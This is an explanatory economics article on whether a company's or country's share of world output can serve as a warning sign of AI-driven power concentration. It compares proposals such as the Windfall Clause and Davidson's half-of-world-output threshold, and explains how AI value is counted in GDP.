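# Share of world economic output controlled through AI as a measure of dangerous concentration

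## What does it mean to control a share of the world's output?

World output is the value of everything that all countries produce in a year, about $128 trillion in 2026. An output share is the fraction of that total that one company or government controls. Economists have long compared countries by output share, but the idea of treating a large share as a danger signal comes from people who study advanced AI. They worry that a company or government whose AI systems can do most human work could produce on its own what now takes a large part of the world's workers, and that it might then need little consent from anyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, starts from the point that economic power is still widely spread, with no country earning more than a quarter of world output and no company earning as much as 1%.

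That comparison mixes two measures. For a country, "earns" means gross domestic product. For a company, it means sales.

### GDP, revenue, profit and wealth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Flour that a mill sells to a baker does not count separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. GDP also equals the sum of every producer's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other producers. World output is the sum of all countries' GDP.

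Suppose a tiny economy makes nothing but jumpers. A farm sells wool to a mill for $20, the mill sells finished jumpers to a shop for $60, and the shop sells them to the public for $80.

| Firm | Revenue | Bought from other firms | Value added | Revenue as % of GDP | Value added as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $20 | $0 | $20 | 25% | 25% |
| Mill | $60 | $20 | $40 | 75% | 50% |
| Shop | $80 | $60 | $20 | 100% | 25% |
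| Total | $160 | $80 | $80 | 200% | 100% |

GDP here is $80, the same as the shop's revenue, so dividing revenue by GDP makes the shop look like the entire economy, when it contributed a quarter. All the businesses' revenue percentages add up to 200%, so they can't be shares of GDP. This method especially overstates retailers' contributions, because they are at the end of the supply chain and resell what others have made.

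Of the shop's $20 of value added, say $15 goes on wages, $1 covers wear on the shelves and the till (depreciation), and $4 is left for the owners as profit. The shop is 100%, 25% or 5% of its economy, depending on whether we measure revenue, value added or profit.

Unlike output, which is measured over a year, wealth is measured at a single moment. 80,000 Hours puts the combined fortune of the three richest men at around $1 trillion. That sum is close to 1% of a year's world output, but the three men do not produce or receive 1% of that output. Their fortunes are mostly the price investors put on many future years of profit.

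The best-known confusion of revenue with GDP is from 2000, when Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies claimed that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. They had ranked companies' sales against countries' GDP. De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, redid the ranking with value added. Most firms did not publish enough data to calculate it, so the two added up wages, depreciation and pre-tax profit for each of five large industrial companies, including General Motors and Shell. The total was about 25% of sales. They applied that ratio to every industrial company on the list and 35% to every service company.

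The number of corporations in the top 100 fell from 51 to 37, and only Wal-Mart (44th, between Chile and Pakistan) and Exxon (48th) remained in the top 50. The 50 largest corporations together produced 4.5% as much as the 50 largest countries. By the figures in the source's table, the US economy was about 146 times the size of Wal-Mart, though its text gives 200.

De Grauwe and Camerman's extrapolation is, as they say, "rather crude". It puts DaimlerChrysler's value added at $37.5 billion, while the company's own accounts gave $44.4 billion. Their sum also leaves out interest paid to lenders, which belongs in value added, so the ratios may be too low. In *Factoid watch*, the economist John Quiggin (2003) accepted the correction in principle but had expected a ratio above 25%. Even doubling the ratio would make little difference to the conclusion, since Wal-Mart would move from around the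 size of Pakistan's economy to around the size of South Africa's, and the United States economy would still be more than 70 times larger.

### The largest countries and companies now

80,000 Hours supports its 1% figure with the example of Walmart, whose revenue it gives as $680 billion, or 0.6% of a $110 trillion world economy. Michigan Public's *Amazon dethrones Walmart as the world's biggest company by sales* (2026) gives more recent revenues of $716.9 billion for Amazon in 2025 and $713.2 billion for Walmart in the year to January 2026. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion, so either company's revenue still equals about 0.6% of it.

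The figure is much smaller when measured by value added. De Grauwe and Camerman's 35% ratio of value added to revenue for service companies would give each firm roughly $250 billion, or 0.2% of world output. Even that is probably too high for Walmart, because so much of its revenue goes to suppliers.

The baseline's figure of 25% for the largest country is slightly low. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the IMF's October forecasts, lists the United States at $32.64 trillion and China at $21.55 trillion, or 25.5% and 16.8% of world output. The quoted shares of 25% and 0.6% imply that the largest country is about 40 times the size of the largest company, but the ratio is well over 100 when both are measured by value added.

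These country shares depend on how one converts yuan and rupees into dollars. The figures above use market exchange rates, the prices at which currencies trade. Those rates are a poor way to compare the value of things that nobody ships abroad. Suppose a dollar buys 7 yuan, and a haircut costs 35 yuan in Chengdu and $20 in Cleveland. At market rates, the Chinese haircut adds $5 to world output and the American one adds $20, even though the haircuts are the same. To correct for this, economists use purchasing-power-parity rates, which they choose so that a common basket of goods costs the same in both countries.

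Measuring at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates raises the IMF's figure for world output in 2025 from $118.2 trillion to $210.3 trillion and changes the order of the leading countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world GDP in 2025 at purchasing power parity, the United States 14.6% and India 8.2%, whereas India has only about 3% at market rates. Amazon's revenue falls to about 0.34% of the larger total.

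Which rate better measures a government's power depends on what it wants to buy. Market rates are better for foreign oil, imported chips or a stake in a foreign company, because the government has to pay market prices in a currency the seller will take. Purchasing power parity gives a better estimate of how many soldiers, roads or home-built drones it can afford, since it pays local wages for them. 80,000 Hours' $110 trillion is a total at market rates, so its percentages are comparable with the market-rate figures.

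### Producing, owning and controlling

GDP counts output where it is produced. When a German carmaker builds cars in South Carolina, the value added counts toward American GDP, but the profit goes to the carmaker's shareholders. A country's share of world output therefore differs from the share its citizens or companies own. Federico (2015), in *How does multinational production affect the measurement of competitiveness?*, describes a growing disconnect between indicators based on geography and the ownership of production.

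Controlling output, as distinct from owning or producing it, means deciding what gets made, for whom, and who receives the proceeds. A founder with special voting shares can control a company while owning only a tenth of it. A wartime government can direct factories it does not own. A supplier may be able to dictate terms to customers whose output it neither owns nor produces. Stead and Hobbs are concerned about this last possibility. Their 2026 framework for deciding which concentrations of power are extreme risks, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describes an actor that controls AI infrastructure that governments and industries depend on and uses that position to shape political outcomes.

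The proposals about AI concern control, meaning how much production a single decision-maker could direct to its own purposes. They cite figures for production or income as a proxy, because those are what statistical offices and companies publish. For example, 80,000 Hours writes of "outgrowing the world", in which a country or company becomes much richer than everyone else combined. Stead and Hobbs also imagine an AI developer that sells its systems widely but captures almost all of the economic benefit.

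A share of world output is a loose stand-in for control, and looser for countries than for companies. Nobody controls the 25.5% of world output that the United States produces. Millions of firms and households make the decisions, and the federal government taxes and regulates them within limits set by courts and voters. Amazon's share is only about 0.2%, but a single management directs it. A company with a quarter of world output would therefore represent a far greater concentration of control than a country with the same share.

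Even within a company, owners have limited control over output. Michigan Public reports that Amazon employs 1.6 million people and Walmart more than 2 million. A good part of each company's value added goes to wages, which workers spend as they choose, and workers can also quit, strike or talk to reporters. 80,000 Hours expects automation to shift income from workers to the owners of capital and to let small groups carry out projects that now need huge staffs. If that happens, the owners of an AI-run company with Amazon's value added would control much more of it, and far fewer people could refuse an order.

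### Share of one market

Competition law already has a way of measuring concentration, but it looks at one market at a time. The usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one takes each firm's percentage share of the market, squares it and adds up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. (A merger always adds twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 20 × 10.) A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight.

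The index depends heavily on how one defines the market, and it doesn't measure the market's size. If one company made every industrial valve of a certain kind, in a world market worth $2 billion a year, the index for that market would be 10,000, but the company's revenue would equal less than 0.002% of world output. If a company had 5% of every market on Earth, with 19 equal rivals in each, the index would be 500 in every market, which is very low. Yet the company would hold 5% of world output, or $6.4 trillion a year, about nine times Amazon's revenue.

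Both scores make sense for what economists use the index to measure. De Grauwe and Camerman define a corporation's economic power as its capacity to charge more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. That capacity depends on whether buyers have substitutes and how many competitors there are. The valve-maker has this power, unlike the company with 5% of everything. Writers on AI worry about something closer to command of resources, which a company can use for political or military ends even if it has no power over prices.

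Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. These shares of single markets show who could hold up everyone else's AI, but they don't measure either company's share of world output.

### What counts as dangerous

Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors even when others resist. They call AI-driven power concentration *extreme* when it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power. They must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. And the result must become entrenched, so that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

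Most repressive regimes and cases of severe economic inequality would fall short of this definition, although Stead and Hobbs say that they already do great harm. A company that grew to 5% of world output by selling useful software would meet at most the first part of the definition. The disempowerment it describes can be economic, as when a few developers capture the value that used to go to workers, but it can also be political, military or based on control over what people know. A share of output measures one kind of resource that an actor could use to disempower others. It is mainly evidence of whether the actor has acquired power, and only indirectly of what the actor does with it.

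The past record of large companies is fairly reassuring about entrenchment. De Grauwe and Camerman followed the 10, 20 and 50 largest industrial corporations of 1980 and found that only about half of each group were still in it by 2000. They took this as a sign that corporate power is hard to keep, since a company that soon drops out of the top has little time to build political networks.

Stead and Hobbs give reasons AI might stop that turnover. A lead in AI capability could reinforce itself, so rivals never catch up. Leaders have also always depended on boards, officials and soldiers who could turn against them, and loyal AI systems could take over those people's work. If they are right, two companies with the same output share in a given year could pose very different dangers, depending on whether competitors, staff or governments could still bring each one down.

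## Which shares have been proposed as warning lines?

The most fully worked-out line is a yearly profit equal to 1% of world output. It comes from the windfall clause, a binding contract that an AI company signs long before it has enormous profits, agreeing to donate part of them if they ever arrive. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *windfall clause* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed in *The Windfall Clause* at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

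### The Windfall Clause

The contract divides a company's yearly profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profit, by world output. Brackets like those for income tax then determine the donation. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $128 trillion.

| Profit as % of world output | In dollars | Donated from the profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
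| 0.1–1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of world output, or $2.56 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $128 billion, 1% of the next $1,152 billion ($11.5 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1,280 billion ($256 billion). The total is about $267.5 billion, which is 0.209% of world output and a little over 10% of the firm's profits.

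O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration and expect the final version to differ. They use a share of world output instead of a dollar figure because AI might make the whole economy grow so fast that a profit that looks like a windfall now could later look ordinary. They set the main line at 1% because they found no company in history that had reached it. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only existing company they placed above 0.1%.

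The 1% rate is based on the share of profits that a typical large American company already gives away, which is about 1%, and the 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. The small early payments are meant to give firms practice and to make the commitment easier to enforce, since a firm that has donated for years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

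A high line also keeps the promise cheap, which matters because directors have to justify it to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the delay and the low probability, they put the cost of the promise at about $650 million in 2019, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

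The number marks a level of profit that would be worth sharing and that few firms expect to reach. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to share gains, not to test for danger. They do worry that immense wealth could bring political power, and they think donations would weaken a giant firm a little, but they say that the clause distributes profits and leaves control of the AI in private hands. Even a version of the clause that paid in shares would use non-voting ones. The firm in the example could pay its bill every year and keep $2.3 trillion before tax without giving up any control over its AI.

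A warning line set by profit also corresponds to a larger share of output, measured by value added. In the jumper economy, the shop's profit was a fifth of its value added, so a company with that ratio would produce 5% of world output by the time its profit equalled 1% of world output. An AI company with few employees could cross the line at a much smaller share of output, because hardly any of its value added would go on wages.

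O'Keefe and colleagues confuse world output with total company revenue when they discuss the top bracket. They write that a firm with profits of 10% of world output and a 20% profit margin would take at least half of all the revenue in the world. Its revenue would actually equal half of world output, which is less than half of all companies' combined revenue.

### Would a firm that rich pay?

If two companies are racing to build the same AI system and only one has signed the clause, investors who expect enormous profits will get more for their money from the other, and the more public-spirited company may run short of capital. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a signatory could donate shares instead of cash, then raise money by selling new shares that rank ahead of the donated ones. That would protect the new investors at the expense of the people the clause is meant to benefit. They call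 the objection valid and accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid perverse incentives.

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers and would leave wealth and power more concentrated than ordinary corporate governance does. The original design lends this argument some support, because it suggests winning firms' agreement by giving them some influence over how the money is spent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a technical report on competition to build transformative AI, presents a more hopeful view, in which the clause could make that competition safer.

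The other main objection concerns enforcement. A firm that owed a large sum under the clause would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might defeat every lawsuit, find a loophole, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. Careful drafting can block some of the obvious ways to avoid paying. Counting subsidiaries' profits stops a firm from hiding money in them. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed gains the firm little, because the sale price counts as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest preparing for a firm that fights in court by choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the other side's lawyers, and giving the other side access to any AI that would help the firm win.

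In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any wording of the clause could survive a legal challenge. In a critique that later appeared as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, Leike argued that a firm with $11 trillion in profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. The people who wrote the contract might have had $10 million, a million times less. Leike compared this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners with very little money. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years and the company reportedly spent several million, a ratio below 1,000 to one.

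Leike's $10 trillion is too high under the brackets above. With world output at $128 trillion, a profit of $11 trillion would bring a bill of about $2 trillion, and it makes no sense to spend more than that to avoid the bill. Even at $2 trillion, the ratio would be 200,000 to one. One commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, so beyond some point the judge and the evidence matter more than another billion dollars. That seems right about money spent in court, but it is less reassuring about money spent on choosing the judges or rewriting the law.

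This dispute bears more directly on danger than the 1% line does, because it is about when a company becomes too rich for a contract to bind it. Nobody in the dispute has worked out a figure for that point. Leike's $11 trillion would be 8.6% of current world output, but Leike says the numbers are made up.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing may be cheaper for a firm than refusing, because a firm with windfall profits and no clause would probably face heavy taxes or expropriation. They cite a loose precedent in Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo and made so much money during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare, but the governor turned it down for fear of drawing attention to the size of the profits.

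American antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly won without anticompetitive conduct, so it would be little help against a company that simply outcompeted everyone. This is part of the case for a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues regard the project as urgent because firms will become less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

### The intelligence dividend

*The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) proposes the clause again with lower thresholds and higher rates. A company would pay 1% of its profits above 0.25% of world output, 10% of those above 0.5%, and 25% of those above 1%. The money would go into a permanent fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. Large AI data centers would also pay a small fee on their electricity now, mainly to start the fund.

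The dividend starts at a higher share of world output than the Windfall Clause, whose first payments fall due at 0.1%, but its payments rise faster. A firm earning 1% of world output would owe about $67 billion under the dividend and $11.5 billion under the clause. At 2%, it would owe a dividend of $387 billion, or 15% of its profit.

Valenti chose 0.25% because it is nearly three times what the most profitable firms in history earn, which Valenti puts at roughly $100 billion a year. Crossing that line would therefore be evidence that transformative AI had arrived, but not evidence about how the company behaves. A company could also cross it without transformative AI, because the schedule uses total profits to avoid arguments over which profits come from AI. For example, the company that O'Keefe and colleagues found closest to a windfall sells oil.

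In a shorter post, Valenti, a product manager who claims no training in economics, writes that the original clause has mostly gone unused. Valenti is also "genuinely unsure" about the numbers. Yelizarova shares the aim of spreading the gains and, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system in a future of concentrated AI wealth.

### Rockefeller's fortune and $3 trillion of revenue

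In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, measured concentration by personal wealth. He writes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP at the time. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion.

Amodei's concern is political. He thinks democracy depends on the economy being unable to run without most of the population. If AI lets the economy run without them, a small and very rich group could control government policy, and everyone else would have nothing to bargain with.

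As Amodei points out, the comparison divides a stock (wealth) by a flow (GDP), so it doesn't mean that Rockefeller owned 2% of the American economy. He defends the ratio by noting that national wealth is harder to measure than GDP and that rich people's incomes vary widely from year to year. This is reasonable for comparing Musk with Rockefeller, since the same mismatch applies to both.

This measure can't be used to compare either man with a company that has 1% of world output. Musk's $700 billion is about 0.5% of a year's world output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, and Musk's fortune is under 0.2% of that.

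Another problem with 2% of US GDP as a warning line is that Musk has already crossed it, and Amodei notes that this happened before most of AI's economic impact. Amodei recommends progressive taxation, more philanthropy and AI companies that stay out of partisan politics, but he doesn't tie any of these to a number.

Amodei also imagines that AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the companies that build applications on AI could bring in about $3 trillion a year. Investors might value them at $30 trillion, and some personal fortunes would run well into the trillions.

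That revenue would equal 2.3% of world output, but it belongs to a whole industry, so any single company's share could be much smaller. The industry's value added would also be lower than $3 trillion, because these companies buy from one another.

The derivation, which is in a footnote, does speak of a single company. Amodei puts the value of all labor at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of that labor, at a fifth of what humans cost, would earn:

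$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion

This company would do a quarter of the economy's work. That work would cost $15 trillion at human wages, but because the company charges so little, its revenue would be only 5% of the value of labor and 2.3% of world output. It would fall below a warning line set at, say, 5% of world output by revenue, even though a great deal of production would depend on it.

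### Half of world output and half of tax revenue

Davidson proposes the highest line, at half of world output. A country or trading bloc above it could go on to outgrow everyone else combined, provided that it also stopped its technology from spreading. Davidson applies the same line to a single company. He thinks a company is unlikely to reach it, but calls the outcome "surprisingly plausible".

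80,000 Hours gives a similar account of outgrowing the world but also uses a national measure. In a fictional scenario, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032, and a council of officials and AI executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but the proposal is quietly dropped.

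The tax figure is based on the argument that governments currently have a selfish motive to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, that motive would disappear. The scenario's "majority" is a detail in a story, and 80,000 Hours doesn't propose it as a limit.

A company could pass such a line while it was still small by world standards. For example, if a country produces 0.5% of world output and its government collects a fifth of that, the government's revenue is 0.1% of world output. A company that paid a quarter of its profits in tax there would supply half of that revenue once its profits reached 0.2% of world output. That share is below both the Windfall Clause's 1% and Valenti's 0.25%.

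Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration without giving a numerical threshold. They report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and they list such unequal access as one way an actor could acquire power. A percentage could not determine whether the other two parts of their test, disempowerment and entrenchment, are met.

### The proposals compared

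Davidson's figure of half of world output is the only one here proposed as a threshold for dominance. The Windfall Clause's 1% and the dividend's 0.25% are thresholds for payment. Treating them as warning lines would require a separate argument that a company becomes dangerous at that size.

| Proposal | Quantity | Number | Purpose | Threshold for danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues) | One firm's pre-tax profit | 1% of world output, with small payments from 0.1% | Share gains through donations | No, only read that way |
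| Intelligence dividend (Valenti) | One firm's profit | 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of world output | Pay citizens a dividend | No, though Valenti takes 0.25% as a sign of transformative AI |
| Rockefeller comparison (Amodei) | One person's wealth | 2% of US GDP | Show how concentrated wealth already is | A benchmark for concern, with no set response |
| Revenue scenario (Amodei) | Revenue of the AI industry | $3 trillion a year, or 2.3% of world output | Illustrate future fortunes | No, only read that way |
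| Outgrowing the world (Davidson) | Output of a country, bloc or company | More than 50% of world output | Identify when one economy could leave the rest behind | Yes, if technology doesn't spread |
| Tax scenario (80,000 Hours) | AI companies' share of federal tax revenue | More than 50% | Illustrate a government's dependence | No, a detail in a fictional scenario |
| Extreme concentration (Stead and Hobbs) | Power, disempowerment and entrenchment | None | Decide which cases are extreme risks | Yes, but not a numerical one |

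## How is value made with AI counted in GDP, and who is credited with it?

Suppose a London law firm bills its private clients $100 million a year. It spends $20 million on rent and other supplies from British companies, so its value added is $80 million. It then starts paying an American AI company $10 million a year for access to a model. The same lawyers can now take on more cases, and the firm's billings rise to $130 million.

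The AI company runs its model on chips rented from an American cloud provider, a firm that owns data centers and sells computing time. A rack of 72 AI chips typically costs about $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run, and it rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Suppose the AI company rents one rack for $6.6 million a year.

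| Firm | Country | Revenue | Bought from other firms | Value added | Change in value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | UK | $130m | $30m | $100m | +$20m |
| AI company | US | $10m | $6.6m | $3.4m | +$3.4m |
| Cloud provider | US | $6.6m | $0.2m | $6.4m | +$6.4m |
| Power and maintenance suppliers | US | $0.2m | $0 | $0.2m | +$0.2m |

The changes add up to $30 million, which is what clients now pay on top of the old $100 million. British GDP rises by $20 million. US GDP rises by $10 million, because the law firm's payment is an American export. The AI company made the model, but its value added is about half the cloud provider's.

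The table leaves out the cost of the imported chips. Because the chips last for several years, accountants treat buying them as an investment and don't subtract the cost from the cloud provider's sales. They record it in the year the chips are installed. About two-thirds of the $4.5 million, or $3 million, pays for the server rack. If the rest goes to American construction and equipment, US investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so US GDP rises by $1.5 million. The other $3 million counts toward the GDP of the countries that made the rack.

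In practice, an American company such as Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other firms assemble the servers in places like Mexico. Nvidia's return on its designs belongs in US GDP, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may leave out some of it when the chips are made abroad.

World output grew in this example because the law firm did more work. Suppose it had instead kept its billings at $100 million and dismissed lawyers who cost it $15 million. Its profit would rise by $5 million, but its value added would fall from $80 million to $70 million because it would be buying work its own staff used to do. British GDP would fall by $10 million and US GDP would rise by the same amount. World output would not change until the lawyers found other jobs, but the AI company's share of it would still rise.

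*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) works through a similar case for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. A software designer pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. The accounts credit the AI provider with $25 and the designer with $75. Any productivity gain from the AI should end up in the designer's profit, where nobody can separate it from the rest.

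### Why AI has no line of its own

National accounts sort production by industry and product, using categories older than the AI industry. The BEA's tables distinguish three types of powered circular-saw blade for woodworking but have no product category for AI alone, as Highfill and colleagues point out. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) finds AI spending scattered across data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. Company accounts don't solve the problem, because Google and Meta don't report their AI labs' revenue and profit separately. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that model makers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is closer to sales than to value added.

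Where a sale appears in GDP also depends on the buyer. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, and computing time for training a new model is investment in research. Both add to GDP directly. A business subscription is an intermediate input, which GDP includes only through the price of what the business sells. Korinek and McKelvey say that most AI production is intermediate. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final users because few other businesses have adopted AI so far, but they know of no data on the split. Households can't account for much of AI sales. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, cites bank records suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

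The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook for GDP. Its 2008 edition doesn't mention AI but treats software and research as assets. Spending on an asset counts as investment and adds to GDP, whereas a running cost is counted only as part of the price of another product. The 2025 edition makes two relevant changes.

- **Data.** Data that an organization collects for its own use becomes an asset. It has no selling price, so, as the IMF explains, statisticians value it by adding up what it cost to produce. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* gives experimental results for the United States, where the change raises average measured growth from 2002 to 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points a year.
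- **AI software.** AI gets a sub-heading under computer software, following the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. Countries can use it to report AI separately from other programs. The value of AI that a company builds for itself leaves out the cost of its training data, to avoid counting that data twice.

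The working group would apply the existing rules for software licenses to AI, which can have odd results. The law firm's subscription counts as a service as long as the firm pays regularly and has no long-term contract. If the firm had instead paid $30 million up front for a three-year license and taken on the risks of ownership, the license would count as an investment. The firm's value added would then be $110 million a year instead of $100 million, and British GDP would be $10 million a year higher, for the same legal work and the same total payment. The difference would disappear only in net figures, which subtract depreciation.

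Statistical agencies are now trying to bring together AI activity that is spread across the national accounts. In June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. In Britain, *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes a planned side table that would collect AI activity from many industries while following the rules of the main accounts. The ONS has chosen the relevant products but still has to work out who owns AI assets and which country they belong to.

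*Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, by Korinek and McKelvey, estimates the value of AI computing from the electricity that American data centers use. It works out how many hours of chip time that electricity could power and multiplies them by rental prices, which gives $219 billion in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024. The paper also proposes an "AI GDP", which treats AI as if it were a foreign country that imports electricity and chips and sells its answers to humans. It puts this at about $250 billion for the United States in 2025, or 0.2% of world output. That figure covers a whole industry and depends on a guess that training and everyday use each take about half of the computing.

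### What GDP leaves out or misplaces

GDP mostly records what people pay. If someone gets tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200, measured consumption falls by $200 even if the advice is just as good. The computing behind the free answer is a cost to the AI company and reduces its value added.

GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. One way to estimate this surplus is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without the service for a month. Someone who would want $50 a month to give up a free chatbot gets a surplus of $600 a year. A company with hundreds of millions of such users could matter a great deal to daily life and still have a tiny share of output. But the company can't spend its users' surplus, so this small share is a fair guide to the money it commands.

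Rapid improvements in quality cause a different problem. To measure growth, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quantity, and a better product at the same price should count as more output. Official statistics rarely show quality-adjusted prices falling by more than 20–30% a year, even for technology. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest AI model at each level of performance and found that the price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. Because answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, useful output per dollar rose about 16-fold (35 ÷ 2.2), equivalent to a price fall of 94%.

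If that is right, a British law firm that spends $10 million on AI in each of two successive years gets 16 times as much AI in the second year. Korinek and McKelvey caution that better benchmark scores may not bring an equal gain in economic value, and a contract review probably doesn't become 16 times as useful. Using their price index would raise measured growth in American exports and lower measured growth in Britain, because the firm would appear to use far more imported input to produce the same legal work.

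An output share for a single year uses that year's prices, so it doesn't reflect this improvement. A provider that does 16 times as much work for the same money has the same share as before.

AI that a company builds for its own use is even harder to see in GDP, although the accounts do count it as investment. In one of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a telecommunications company develops $50 of AI research and $50 of software in-house, and both go into GDP. But because the work isn't sold, statisticians usually have to value it at what it cost to produce. If an AI company's own model uses $1 million of computing to write a program that used to take $50 million of engineers' time, measured investment could be close to $1 million. A company that kept its best model for its own research would look smaller in the accounts than one that sold access to it.

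Profits can also be counted in the GDP of a country where little of the work took place. Suppose the AI company's $3.4 million of value added consists of $1.4 million in wages and $2 million in profit. The company transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in Ireland, which bills the law firm, pays the cloud provider and reimburses the American parent for its staff. The $2 million of profit then counts toward Irish GDP, and the sale adds only $8 million to US GDP instead of $10 million.

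Gross national income (GNI) corrects for this by crediting income to the country where its owners live. It takes GDP, adds income that residents earn abroad and subtracts income that foreigners earn in the country. If we ignore Irish tax, the $2 million goes back to the United States, and US GNI rises by the full $10 million. Carpinelli and colleagues say it is unclear how far such internal pricing distorts the reported profits of American cloud companies. Coyle and Poquiz, economists at Cambridge, list cross-border inputs among the main gaps in AI statistics. Shifting profits doesn't change a company's share of world output, but it can make the country that hosts an AI company look less dominant than it is.

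### Value created and value captured

The value an AI model creates includes everything that users, suppliers and the AI company gain from it. The value the company captures is the part it keeps. In the example, clients pay for $30 million of extra legal work and the AI company makes $2 million in profit, so it captures about 7% of the value. The fraction is lower if some clients would have paid more than they did.

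The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators captured a very small fraction of the gain. "Schumpeterian" profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits a firm earns from innovating, beyond an ordinary return on its capital.

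Nordhaus inferred these profits from data on whole industries. When a new technique cuts costs, the innovator can keep prices up and earn a wider margin, or competition can force prices down, to customers' benefit. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits and estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first and that this advantage then shrank by about 20% a year.

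A simplified formula shows how these two numbers lead to such a small total. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 every year forever. At a discount rate *r*, those savings are worth 1/*r* today. The innovator's part starts at *a* and shrinks at a rate *d*, so it is worth *a*/(*r* + *d*). The fraction that the innovator captures is therefore:

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

With *a* at 7%, *d* at 20% and a discount rate of 9%, this comes to 2.2%. Most of the loss comes from the low starting share, and imitation then removes about two-thirds of that share.

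This is an average over an economy in which most firms have many competitors, so it may not apply to a dominant AI provider. If a provider kept half of the gain at first and lost only 5% of its advantage a year, the same formula would give 32%. Even a monopolist usually leaves its customers part of the gain, because it can't charge each of them the most they would pay. In the textbook case, with one price for everyone and a straight-line demand curve, the monopolist gets two-thirds of the gains from trade.

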